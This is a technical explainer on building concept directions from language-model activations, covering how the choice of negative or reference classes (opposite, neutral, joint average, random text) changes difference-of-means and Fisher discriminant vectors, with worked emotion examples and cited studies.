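# Extracting a concept direction from activations: one reference class or all the negatives together

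## Concept directions and the choice of negatives

A concept direction is a vector in a neural network's activation space that represents one concept, such as joy, truthfulness or the presence of stripes in an image. Researchers use these vectors to detect a concept in what a network is processing and to steer the network's output toward it. The usual method is to run texts that show the concept through the network, average the activations, and subtract the average over a reference set of other texts. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies this method to a generative network for particle physics, calls this difference of means the most common way to build a steering vector in language models.

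The recipe does not specify the other texts. For joy, they could be sad texts, texts without emotion, or a pool of texts expressing all the other emotions. Each choice gives a different vector, and someone may label any of them "joy".

### Activations, detection and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, this vector belongs to the residual stream, a running sum. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, describe it as the token's input embedding (its initial vector) plus the outputs of all the blocks up to and including that layer. Because blocks add to the sum, a researcher can add a vector too, and the later layers will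 process it. The activation vector has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model, and several thousand in the models that Sadeghi and Becker studied.

A text has many tokens, but comparing texts requires one vector per text. Sadeghi and Becker use the vector at the last token. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, average the vectors over all the tokens. The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average of the text vectors over all the texts in a class $c$.

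Detection means projecting an activation $h$ onto the concept direction $v$. The score is the dot product $v \cdot h$, and the concept counts as present if the score exceeds a threshold. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of detection and steering methods, scores every token this way and gives the whole text its highest token score.

Steering means adding the direction while the model writes:

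$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, with positive values strengthening the concept and negative values suppressing it. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built a software framework for steering called EasySteer, give the example of asking a model to comfort Alice, whose dog has died. The unsteered model offers condolences, but with a happiness vector added, it describes losing a pet as "a very special and joyful occasion".

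A vector that works well for detecting a concept may work less well for steering, and vice versa. In the three models that Sadeghi and Becker tested, the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was never the best one for steering.

### What a reference removes

Subtracting a reference average removes whatever the two averages have in common. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) reports that language-model activations are typically offset from the origin in a consistent direction, so the two averages generally share at least this offset. An average over joyful texts alone contains that offset, along with anything else the texts share in topic, style or length.

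Some researchers average the positive examples and subtract nothing. In their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) describe a study of abusive-language classifiers whose researchers did this so that the result would not depend on a random sample of negatives. When researchers do subtract the average of a set of reference texts, a property cancels if the reference texts have as much of it as the target texts, and stays in the vector if they have more or less.

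### Four references for joy

Take a collection of texts in $K$ classes, for instance $K$ emotions. Write $\mu_t$ for the mean of the target class, here joy, and $\mu_j$ for the mean of a negative class, meaning a class of examples that count as not showing the concept. The grand mean is the average of all the class means, the target's included:

$$\mu_G = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\mu_c$$

A researcher might first subtract the sadness mean from the joy mean. The vector $\mu_{\text{joy}} - \mu_{\text{sad}}$ is a pairwise mean difference, the target's mean minus the mean of one other class, with sadness as an opposite reference. It is meant to measure whether a text is more joyful than sad. Joyful and sad texts both carry emotion, so emotional charge largely cancels. The calculation doesn't include angry texts, so we can't predict where they will fall on the scale.

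Steering with this difference toward joy also steers away from sadness. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) measured the effect on concepts with two poles. Adding the positive mean minus the negative mean gave a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts and 0.16 on negative ones, while the reversed vector gave 0.21 and 0.72. Such a vector is useful for moving between the poles but works poorly for making a model talk about the concept in general.

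With emotion-free text as a neutral reference, the vector is $\mu_{\text{joy}} - \mu_{\text{neutral}}$, which measures how joyful text differs on average from text without emotion. *DUET* (2026), a method for controlling emotion in synthetic speech, starts from this difference for each emotion. Part of the difference reflects emotion in general, so an angry text may score higher on the joy vector than a flat one. The result can also depend on which kind of neutral text is used. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) compares descriptive-neutral with attitudinal-neutral text. For one concept in Gemma-2B, a single line along the mean difference reconstructed the contrast with 37% fidelity against the descriptive set and 76% against the attitudinal set, and the 95% intervals did not overlap.

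The joint reference is the average of all the other emotions:

$$\mu_t - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq t}\mu_j$$

This joint mean contrast measures how joy differs from the average of the other emotions. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) builds its vectors this way, contrasting a target style, such as joy, with the remaining styles. Xenos and colleagues subtract $\mu_G$ instead, which changes the vector's length but not its direction. The joint contrast cancels emotional charge, as the contrast with sadness does, but doesn't require choosing an opposite emotion. That is useful for a concept like surprise, which has no obvious opposite.

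Random text is the easiest reference to collect. The vector $\mu_{\text{joy}} - \mu_{\text{random}}$ captures whatever distinguishes this set of joyful texts from random text. That includes joy, but also emotion in general and first-person narration if the joyful examples have more of them. AxBench does something similar by using one set of ordinary responses as the negatives for every concept. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and the model under study wrote the negatives, so the difference between the averages could also reflect which model wrote the text.

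To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose an activation had only four components: emotional charge, pleasantness, arousal, and diary-like style. Joyful diary entries are at (1, 1, 1, 1), sad ones at (1, −1, −1, 1), angry ones at (1, −1, 1, 1) and disgusted ones at (1, −1, 0, 1). Emotion-free diary entries are at (0, 0, 0, 1) and random text is at (0, 0, 0, 0). The joint reference is the average of the sad, angry and disgusted vectors.

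| Reference | Direction | Joyful text | Sad text | Angry text | Emotion-free diary entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness (opposite) | (0, 2, 2, 0) | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Emotion-free diary text (neutral) | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of other emotions (joint) | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 3 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Random text | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The vectors differ in length, so scores are comparable only within a row. Joy scores highest on all four directions, far above sadness, so testing only joyful and sad texts would reveal no problem with any of them. The directions differ on anger, which scores the same as the emotion-free entry with the sadness reference, higher with the neutral reference, and lower with the joint reference. With random text as the reference, the emotion-free entry scores one point for "joy" only because it is a diary entry.

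Real activations have no labelled entries, and real emotions are less tidy than those in the toy example, but one feature of the example has some support. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), positive and negative emotions diverge along two arms from a neutral vertex. A straight line from anger to joy therefore crosses the gap between the arms and misses neutral, so "away from the opposite" and "away from neutral" are different directions.

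### Names that mislead

The word "contrastive" causes the most trouble. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from multiple-choice questions. They append to each question $p$ either the answer letter $c_p$ that matches the behavior they want or the letter $c_n$ that matches its opposite. They record the activation $a$ at that letter, subtract within each pair, and average over the dataset $D$:

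$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\in D} \big[a(p, c_p) - a(p, c_n)\big]$$

Contrastive activation addition averages the differences between paired activations, which is equivalent to subtracting one class's mean from the other's. It therefore gives an ordinary pairwise mean difference, with the opposite of the target as the reference class. "Contrastive" refers to the pairs of positive and negative prompts. Pairing is still useful because both prompts in a pair share the same question, so its topic cancels. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) does the same for emotions, using responses that match in content but differ in affect. The method never compares the target with all the other classes together.

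Contrastive covariance steering (CCS), the method of Xenos and colleagues, subtracts the grand mean and then filters the result using the scatter of every class. The abbreviation CCS also refers to contrast-consistent search, an older method that looks for a truth direction without labels.

"Difference-in-means", "DiffMean", "mean difference" and "mass-mean" are all names for the same calculation, the mean of the positives minus the mean of the negatives. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) traces the last name to "Mass Mean Shift", a 2023 technique by Li and colleagues that moved activations along the line between the averages for true and false sentences. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used the same vector as a detector, the mass-mean probe. Later work has kept the term. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses it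 for the difference between the means for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. *MURANO* (2026), a toolkit for interpretability experiments, computes the true mean minus the false mean and comes within 0.03 of Marks and Tegmark's steering results. However, Marks and Tegmark also define a second mass-mean probe, which corrects the difference for the spread of the data and so generally points in a different direction.

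Methods with the same name and formula can subtract different references. "DiffMean" in AxBench subtracts ordinary responses, whereas the standard DiffMean in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* subtracts the opposite pole. Labels for the reference itself can be more misleading, as in two papers that use joint references. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) takes scenarios in six emotional variants, subtracts the average over the six, and calls that average a "neutral baseline", although it includes no emotion-free text. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) gives each of six emotions an "opposite set" of 500 sentences sampled from the other five.

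*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) uses clearer terms for features learned from a model's internal signals. A pairwise feature separates two classes, and a one-sided feature separates one class from its alternatives. Six emotions give fifteen pairwise features but only six one-sided ones, which is one reason to prefer a joint reference when there are many classes.

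### Early history

Researchers were adding vectors to change single attributes before language-model steering existed. By 2016, they had found directions in image generators that put a smile on a face. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept activation vector in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* as a way to examine image classifiers. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations for pictures showing a concept, such as stripes, from those for random pictures. They used the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept's direction. This vector can differ from the difference of means because the classifier also responds to how the examples are spread.

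Kim and colleagues saw that random negatives were a weak point, because even an arbitrary set of pictures produces a vector. They repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random batches, and kept a concept only if its measured influence on the network's predictions was consistent across runs. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) later studied skin-lesion images and found that the choice of negatives can substantially change what a concept activation vector means.

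The choice between one reference class and all the negatives together has existed from the start. Kim and colleagues describe "relative" vectors for telling related concepts apart. An analyst can train a vector for one concept against a single other concept or against all the others combined, such as stripes against dots and mesh together.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to steering language models, with far less data. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts and no classifier. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to the model's residual stream. According to the paper, the negative prompt can express either the opposite of the target or indifference. For a vector about weddings, they used a blank prompt as the negative. At the best layer,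 more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's steered completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, so Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs. They tested seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal, in Llama 2 chat models. Their method requires an opposite that can be written down. Mean-centring, introduced the same month, offered an approach for concepts without one. It needs only examples of the desired behavior, and it subtracts the offset that activations have in general. Within a few months, *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Model* (2024) reported steering toward the labelled emotions in the GoEmotions dataset. On factual prompts in that paper, vectors computed from recorded activations steered much more stably than trained vectors.

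## What averaging the negatives does

A little algebra relates the joint mean contrast to the pairwise mean differences and shows that several different published formulas give the same direction.

### Different formulas, the same direction

Start with the target mean minus the average of the $K-1$ negative class means. The target mean equals the average of $K-1$ copies of itself, so it can go inside the sum:

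$$\mu_t-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq t}\mu_j=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq t}(\mu_t-\mu_j)$$

The joint mean contrast is therefore the average of the pairwise mean differences. In the four-component example, joy minus sadness is (0, 2, 2, 0), joy minus anger is (0, 2, 0, 0) and joy minus disgust is (0, 2, 1, 0). Their average is (0, 2, 1, 0), the joint direction in the table. Likewise, a text's score on the joint direction is the mean of its scores on the $K-1$ pairwise directions, so a high score against one class can offset a low score against another.

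In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) compute this contrast for eight emotions in two Qwen2.5 models, using 7,417 texts from GoEmotions.

When researchers subtract the grand mean instead, part of the target mean cancels against itself:

$$\mu_t-\mu_G=\frac{K-1}{K}\,\mu_t-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\neq t}\mu_j=\frac{K-1}{K}\Big(\mu_t-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq t}\mu_j\Big)$$

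Subtracting the grand mean of all $K$ classes instead of the mean of the negatives leaves the direction unchanged and multiplies the vector's length by $(K-1)/K$. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) subtracts the grand mean of 171 emotions, which shortens the vectors by less than 1%. With two classes, the vectors would be half as long. Two classes also leave only one negative, so subtracting the mean of the negatives gives the pairwise difference. The choice between one reference class and all the negatives therefore arises only with three or more classes.

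*Do LLMs "Feel"?* computes the same direction in a different order. It first subtracts the average of each scenario's six variants, then averages over scenarios. If every scenario has all six variants, the order of averaging doesn't matter and the result is $\mu_t-\mu_G$. The method then also subtracts the global mean, which is already zero by that point.

It is zero because joint contrasts always cancel out across the whole set of classes. The deviations $\mu_c-\mu_G$ sum to zero by the definition of an average, and so do their rescaled versions. As Khan and colleagues note, eight such directions therefore span at most seven dimensions. The joy vector is minus the sum of the other seven vectors, so a researcher who has computed seven of them gets no new information from the eighth. The difference between two joint contrasts is also familiar:

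$$v_{\text{joy}}-v_{\text{sad}}=\frac{K}{K-1}(\mu_{\text{joy}}-\mu_{\text{sad}})$$

A set of joint contrasts thus still contains every pairwise mean difference, and anyone with the vectors can recover them by subtraction.

A third version uses the entire dataset as the negative set, target examples included. Let $p$ be the target's share of the examples and $\bar h_N$ the average over all the negative examples. Then

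$$\mu_t-\big[p\,\mu_t+(1-p)\,\bar h_N\big]=(1-p)\,(\mu_t-\bar h_N)$$

Including the target's examples in the average of the negatives only multiplies the vector by $1-p$, where $p$ is the target's share of the examples averaged. Sampling error shrinks by the same factor, so the direction is no noisier.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used this version in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* for behaviors such as backtracking, where a model switches from one approach to another. They collected 500 chains of reasoning from distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and had GPT-4o label the passages. A passage of backtracking has no natural matched counterexample, so they subtracted the average over the full dataset. They then rescaled each vector to the length of the average activation, which removes the factor $1-p$. The identity is only approximate here because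 it requires the target examples to have the same relative weights in both averages. They averaged the labelled passages within each chain first, so a chain that backtracks once counts as much as one that backtracks ten times.

The average $\bar h_N$ weights each negative class by its number of examples, whereas the joint mean contrast weights the classes equally. The two averages agree when the classes have equal numbers of examples, but otherwise the resulting directions can be very different.

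### Emotion in general and joy in particular

To see what cancels, write each class mean as a sum of parts. For an emotion $c$,

$$\mu_c=m+f+u_c$$

Here $m$ is the common part, which all text shares. The family part $f$ is what all the emotions share and neutral text lacks, such as emotional charge. The class part $u_c$ belongs to one emotion alone. The mean of a neutral class is $\mu_0=m+u_0$, where $u_0$ stands for the peculiarities of the neutral texts. The references then give:

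| Reference | What remains |
|---|---|
| Neutral | $f+u_t-u_0$ |
| One other emotion, $j$ | $u_t-u_j$ |
| Average of all other emotions | $u_t-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq t}u_j$ |

All of them remove the common part. The neutral reference keeps the family part, and the other two remove it.

The better choice depends on the text the direction is applied to. If a detector has to find joyful messages among shipping notices and meeting minutes, the family part is useful because most of the negatives lack it. If the detector has to tell joy from anger, the family part raises both scores equally and only adds false alarms. Steering flat prose toward joy requires adding emotional charge as well, whereas a sad poem already has the charge and requires only the difference between sadness and joy.

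Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, measured how large the family part can be in Moshi, a speech model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli fed it recordings of ten speakers, with 800 clips per emotion, and subtracted the neutral mean from the means for anger, happiness, sadness and surprise. To see how much changing the speakers alters a direction, Kuli also computed each direction separately from two halves of the speakers and compared the results by cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The anger direction from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other half, and 0.60 with the surprise direction. For happiness, the cosine was 0.60 between the two halves and 0.59 with surprise. For these three emotions, changing the emotion altered the direction hardly more than changing the speakers did.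 For sadness, the cosine between the two halves was 0.58 higher than the cosine with the nearest other emotion.

Steering followed this pattern. When Kuli added the anger direction, an automatic classifier gave the resulting speech an average probability of 0.18 for anger and 0.33 for happiness. With the surprise direction, the figures were 0.14 for surprise and 0.46 for happiness. A linear classifier trained on Moshi's activations at one of the steered layers told anger, happiness and surprise apart with 68% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, so the activations contained distinctions that the differences of means from neutral mostly left out.

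Such high cosines could also come from the shared reference, because every direction with the same neutral reference contains the same $-u_0$. If the class parts are perpendicular and equally long and there is no family part, two directions $u_a-u_0$ and $u_b-u_0$ still have a cosine of 0.5. Under the same assumptions, any two joint contrasts have a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, or about −0.14 for eight emotions, so a slightly negative cosine between them doesn't show that the emotions are opposites. In Kuli's data, the neutral recordings can't explain most of the overlap between anger, happiness and surprise, because sadness has the same neutral reference and its cosine with the nearest other emotion is at most 0.42. The overlap more likely comes from high arousal.

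This means that emotions can form smaller families within the larger one, and the joint contrast removes only part of what a smaller family shares. If $m$ of the $K$ classes share some component, and the target is one of them, the average of the negatives includes the component with weight $(m-1)/(K-1)$. The joint contrast keeps the rest:

$$1-\frac{m-1}{K-1}=\frac{K-m}{K-1}$$

If three of the four emotions were high-arousal, the anger direction would keep a third of the arousal component. A component shared by all $K$ classes disappears. Four of the eight emotions that Khan and colleagues used are positive, so the joy vector keeps $4/7$ of whatever the positive emotions share. It should therefore still be easy to tell positive from negative feeling using the joint contrasts, and it was. A classifier given only a tweet's eight emotion scores identified its sentiment with 89% accuracy in the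 smaller Qwen model and 91% in the larger one. Classifiers given the full activation were more accurate.

Removing all of the shared part can remove too much. Kuli computed the main direction common to the four emotion vectors and removed half or all of each vector's component along it. With half removed, the average probability of anger rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and the probability of happiness fell from 0.33 to 0.16. With all of it removed, anger dropped to 0.02 and happiness to 0.04, so the speech was no longer recognizable as either. Surprise got worse even with half removed, while sadness hardly changed. Kuli scaled every vector to the same length before adding it, so the failure did not come from adding a shorter vector.

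Fully projecting out the family part removes more than a joint contrast does, though. Subtracting an average takes the same amount from every emotion, so an emotion with more arousal than the rest keeps the excess, which projection would also remove. The experiment supports the idea that a model speaking neutrally needs some of the family part to become angry, but it doesn't test the joint contrast.

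Two recent recipes for emotion vectors differ on this point, though both use neutral text to clean the vectors. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* subtracts the grand mean over emotions. It then removes from every vector the main directions along which neutral texts vary, taking enough of them to account for half the variance. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) averages the activations of nine stories per emotion and removes directions derived from 40 neutral stories, but it does not subtract the average emotion. Neutral stories vary in subject and style but not much in emotion, so removing their directions should leave most of $f$ in place. Two emotion vectors from this recipe would then look more alike than the same two from the replication, and a reader comparing cosines across the papers could mistake a difference in subtraction for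 a difference between models.

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* uses the average over six emotions as a "neutral baseline". This average is $m+f$ plus the average class part. It equals a neutral mean only if the emotions share nothing that neutral text lacks and their peculiarities average out to those of neutral text. The paper defends the assumption on the grounds that steering with the vectors succeeded in 91% of the held-out tests. But calling the average neutral doesn't change the vectors, so their success shows that differences from the average emotion are enough to steer with, without establishing that the average is neutral.

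### Protection from one reference's peculiarities

A pairwise mean difference subtracts all of $u_j$, the part specific to the one reference class, so "joy minus sadness" is as much about sadness as about joy. The joint contrast instead subtracts the average of the negatives' class-specific parts, which is short if those parts point in unrelated directions.

To put numbers on this, assume that the class parts are independent and equally long, with length $s$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent vectors are almost perpendicular. The pairwise difference $u_t-u_j$ then has length $s\sqrt2$, and its cosine with the target's own part is

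$$\frac{u_t\cdot(u_t-u_j)}{s\cdot s\sqrt2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71$$

This corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. The average of $K-1$ perpendicular parts has length $s/\sqrt{K-1}$, so the cosine for the joint contrast is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{K-1}}}=\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K}}$$

For 11 classes this is 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees. Most of the gain comes early, since five negatives already give 0.91.

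Real negatives are rarely independent. If grief, despair and loneliness are all on the list, averaging won't remove what their class parts share. Suppose the class parts of any two negatives have a cosine of $\rho$, and the target's part is still perpendicular to all of them. The squared length of the average is then $s^2\,[1+(K-2)\rho]/(K-1)$, which approaches $\rho s^2$ rather than zero as $K$ grows.

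| Number of classes $K$ | Cosine with the target's part, independent negatives | Cosine with the target's part, negatives with $\rho=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 51 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The cosine never exceeds 0.88 when the negatives are related, no matter how many a researcher adds. Averaging a few dissimilar classes works better than averaging many similar ones.

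Xenos and colleagues varied the number of extra concepts that contrastive covariance steering uses as negatives, from none to 50. Five to 10 extra concepts improved steering markedly. The score was 0.811 with 10, peaked at 0.814 with 20, and was lower with 50. This roughly fits the calculation for the mean, which predicts a plateau but doesn't explain the decline at 50. The extra concepts changed the filter as well as the average, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the average.

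*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* shows how much the choice of reference can matter by comparing sentences about depression with several kinds of reference. One target sentence says that the writer's usual hobbies "have lost all their appeal". The flourishing version describes excitement and delight, the ordinary-functioning version says the hobbies interest the writer about as much as before, and the explicit-absence version says they have not lost their appeal. For each kind of reference, the researchers computed the mean difference between target and reference activations on some topics, then measured how much of the corresponding difference on other topics lay along the same line. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 23% for flourishing, 35% for ordinary functioning and 80% for explicit absence of the symptom.

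The high figure does not show that explicit absence is the best reference. With that reference, the target and reference sentences differ mainly by a "not", which may be a more uniform difference than the one between misery and delight. The direction could carry over well to new topics because it represents negation. Contrasting the target with all three references together would reduce the influence of negation to a third, but it would also dilute whatever is useful about the contrast with explicit absence. The data set is also small, with 24 topics about depression, and the 95% interval for flourishing runs from 8% to 55%.

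One might also expect the joint contrast to be a more precise estimate, because it uses more text. Under equal conditions, it isn't. Suppose that each class has $n$ texts, that each component of a text's activation varies around its class mean with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that all the class means are equally far from one another. The independent, equally long class parts above have this property. The length of the true vector and the standard error of each component are then:

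| | Length of the true vector | Standard error per component | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise difference | $s\sqrt{2}$ | $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ | $s\sqrt{n}/\sigma$ |
| Joint mean contrast | $s\sqrt{K/(K-1)}$ | $\sigma\sqrt{K/((K-1)n)}$ | $s\sqrt{n}/\sigma$ |

Averaging the negatives reduces the noise, but it also removes $u_j$, which was part of the length of the pairwise vector. The two effects cancel exactly, so the ratio of length to noise stays the same. A researcher who takes all $(K-1)n$ negative texts from one reference class gets a higher ratio than the joint contrast does, by a factor of $\sqrt{2(K-1)/K}$, or 35% for 11 classes. That estimate is more precise, but half of the vector it estimates comes from the reference class. Averaging protects against the peculiarities of a single class, which are separate from the sampling variability that researchers have measured with redrawn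 examples.

Averaging the negatives also does not remove peculiarities of the target's examples. These are part of $u_t$ and stay in the vector unless the reference texts share them.

### Different negatives, the same average

The joint mean contrast uses only the average of the negatives, so any two sets of negatives with the same average give the same direction, even if one set forms a tight cluster and the other consists of two groups on opposite sides of the target.

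Consider a target class with its mean at (2, 0) and two negative classes, A at (−4, 0) and B at (3, 1). If the horizontal axis is pleasantness, the target might be contentment, A grief and B elation. The average of A and B is (−0.5, 0.5), so the joint direction is

$$(2,0)-(-0.5,0.5)=(2.5,-0.5)$$

On this direction, contentment (the target) scores 5, A scores −10 and elation (B) scores 7. Elation scores higher than contentment even though the direction is meant to represent contentment, so any threshold low enough to accept an average contentment text also accepts an average elation text.

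If A and B are replaced with two classes that both lie at (−0.5, 0.5), the direction stays the same, and so does the average score of the negatives, −1.5. But both negative classes now score −1.5, far below the target's 5, so the direction separates the target from each of them. We can't tell the two situations apart from the direction and the average score alone.

What the joint contrast does guarantee is weaker. Let $v$ be the joint direction and $\bar\mu_N$ the average of the negative means. The gap between the target's score and the average score of the negatives is

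$$v\cdot(\mu_t-\bar\mu_N)=\lVert v\rVert^2$$

This is always positive unless $v$ is zero. In the example it is 6.5, the distance from −1.5 to 5. Only the average of the negatives is guaranteed to score below the target, so a very low score for A can offset a very high score for B. This can happen when one negative class lies far from the target and another lies close to it or beyond it. If all the classes are equally far apart, it can't happen, because each negative class mean scores below the target by the same amount.

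Using a single reference class doesn't solve the problem here, because each difference separates the target only from the class used to compute it. The difference from A is (6, 0), which measures pleasantness alone, and B scores higher than the target on it. The difference from B is (−1, −1), and although B scores below the target on that direction, A scores above it. Some directions do separate the target from both negatives, and Fisher's discriminant, which also uses the spread of the classes, can find one.

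So can a plain average, given the right proportions of A and B. Let $a$ be A's share of the negatives. Their average is $(3-7a,\;1-a)$, and the direction is

$$v=(7a-1,\;a-1)$$

The target outscores A by $v\cdot(6,0)=6(7a-1)$, which is positive only if $a>1/7$, and outscores B by $v\cdot(-1,-1)=2-8a$, which is positive only if $a<1/4$. The direction therefore separates the target from both classes only if A's share, $a$, is between $1/7$ and $1/4$. Scores in the table are comparable only within a row.

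| Negatives | Direction | Target | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (6, 0) | 12 | −24 | 18 |
| Half A, half B | (2.5, −0.5) | 5 | −10 | 7 |
| 20% A, 80% B | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.8 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| 10% A, 90% B | (−0.3, −0.9) | −0.6 | 1.2 | −1.8 |
| B only | (−1, −1) | −2 | 4 | −4 |

Going from equal shares to 90% B turns the direction by about 97 degrees, even though the concept, the target texts and the classes of negatives stay the same. Someone who pools all the negative texts under one label may never see the proportions, since they depend on what was easy to collect.

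Venhoff and colleagues' full-dataset average weights each behavior by how often it occurs in the reasoning chains. Tasks with more recalled facts and less deduction would change the reference for backtracking even if the model backtracked in the same way. Khan and colleagues avoid this by averaging the class means, so an emotion with thousands of labelled texts counts no more than one with a few hundred.

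Even with equal weights, the direction depends on how the negatives are divided into classes. If an annotator splits elation into four finer classes, all with their means at (3, 1), A's share of the negatives falls from a half to a fifth, and the direction separates contentment from everything else. With six finer classes, A's share is $1/7$, and grief scores the same as contentment. The class means are enough to catch such failures before any steering or detection. Scoring each negative mean separately on the finished direction, instead of only their average, would have revealed the problem with B.

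## Directions that use the spread of the classes

The joint mean contrast scored elation above contentment because it depends only on averages. Fisher's linear discriminant, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, also depends on how far individual texts stray from those averages. It is the direction $w$ that maximizes

$$J(w)=\frac{\big(w\cdot(\mu_t-\mu_{\text{rest}})\big)^2}{w^\top\Sigma\,w}$$

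Here $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the mean of the pooled negatives, so the numerator is the squared gap between the two groups' average scores. The denominator is the variance of the scores within the groups. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much activations vary along each axis and which variations occur together. It is the average of the target's covariance matrix and that of the pooled negatives. The maximum is at

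$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_t-\mu_{\text{rest}})$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides each component of the mean difference along the principal axes of $\Sigma$ by the variance along that axis, so high-variance axes count for less. The second mass-mean probe of Marks and Tegmark has this form. If activations vary equally in all directions, the division changes only the vector's length, so Fisher's discriminant points in the same direction as the mean difference.

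### Scatter between the negatives

Pooling several negative classes under one label changes $\Sigma$. With equal numbers of texts per class, the covariance of the pooled group has two parts:

$$\Sigma_{\text{rest}}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq t}\Sigma_j+\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq t}(\mu_j-\mu_{\text{rest}})(\mu_j-\mu_{\text{rest}})^\top$$

The spread of the pooled negatives combines the spread of texts within each class with the scatter between classes. For example, a pool of grief and elation texts varies widely in pleasantness even if every grief text is equally unpleasant. This variation counts as noise in Fisher's formula, so the direction gives less weight to any axis on which the negatives differ from one another.

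In the last example, contentment was at (2, 0), grief (A) at (−4, 0) and elation (B) at (3, 1). Suppose that texts vary around their class means with variance 1 in every direction, and that the target and the pooled negatives count equally in $\Sigma$. Grief and elation each lie (3.5, 0.5) from their common mean, on opposite sides, so

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}12.25&1.75\\1.75&0.25\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}7.125&0.875\\0.875&1.125\end{pmatrix}$$

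The variance is 7.25 along the line from grief to elation and 1 at right angles to it. The joint mean contrast (2.5, −0.5) has a component of 2.40 along that line and 0.85 across it. Fisher's formula divides each component by the variance in its direction, which reduces the first to 0.33 and leaves the second at 0.85. The resulting direction is proportional to (3.25, −5.75). Contentment now ranks first on it with a score of 6.5, followed by elation at 4 and grief at −13.

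The lead over elation is narrow, though. To compare directions of different lengths, divide the gap between two class means by the standard deviation of the scores within a class:

| Direction | Vector | Margin over grief | Margin over elation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from grief | (6, 0) | 6.00 | −1.00 |
| Difference from elation | (−1, −1) | −4.24 | 1.41 |
| Joint mean contrast | (2.5, −0.5) | 5.88 | −0.78 |
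| Fisher's discriminant | (3.25, −5.75) | 2.95 | 0.38 |
| Equal margins | (1, −7) | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If the noise is Gaussian, a margin of 0.38 means that a random contentment text outscores a random elation text only about 61% of the time. The difference from elation alone reaches 84%, but it ranks grief above contentment. The direction in the last row has the largest possible worst margin. Fisher's discriminant approaches this direction as the noise within classes shrinks, because the scatter between grief and elation then dominates $\Sigma$. If the standard deviation of the noise rises above 1.5, elation outscores contentment even on Fisher's direction.

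Down-weighting the directions along which the negatives vary most can also do harm. Suppose the target is joy and the negatives are despair, boredom and calm. The negatives differ mainly in pleasantness, but pleasantness also separates joy from all of them. Fisher's discriminant would rely less on pleasantness and more on whatever else happens to distinguish the joyful texts, such as their length.

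For activations with 4,096 entries, the covariance matrix contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and it has no inverse when there are fewer texts than entries. The usual remedy is to add a small constant $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry. Raitoharju and Iosifidis (2019), in *Null Space Analysis for Class-Specific Discriminant Learning*, point out that the choice of $\lambda$ can change the results considerably. In the example, any $\lambda$ above 1.25 puts elation back in first place. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction turns back toward the joint mean contrast, so a heavily regularized Fisher direction may be nearly the same as the one from plain averaging.

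### One-vs-rest and softmax probes

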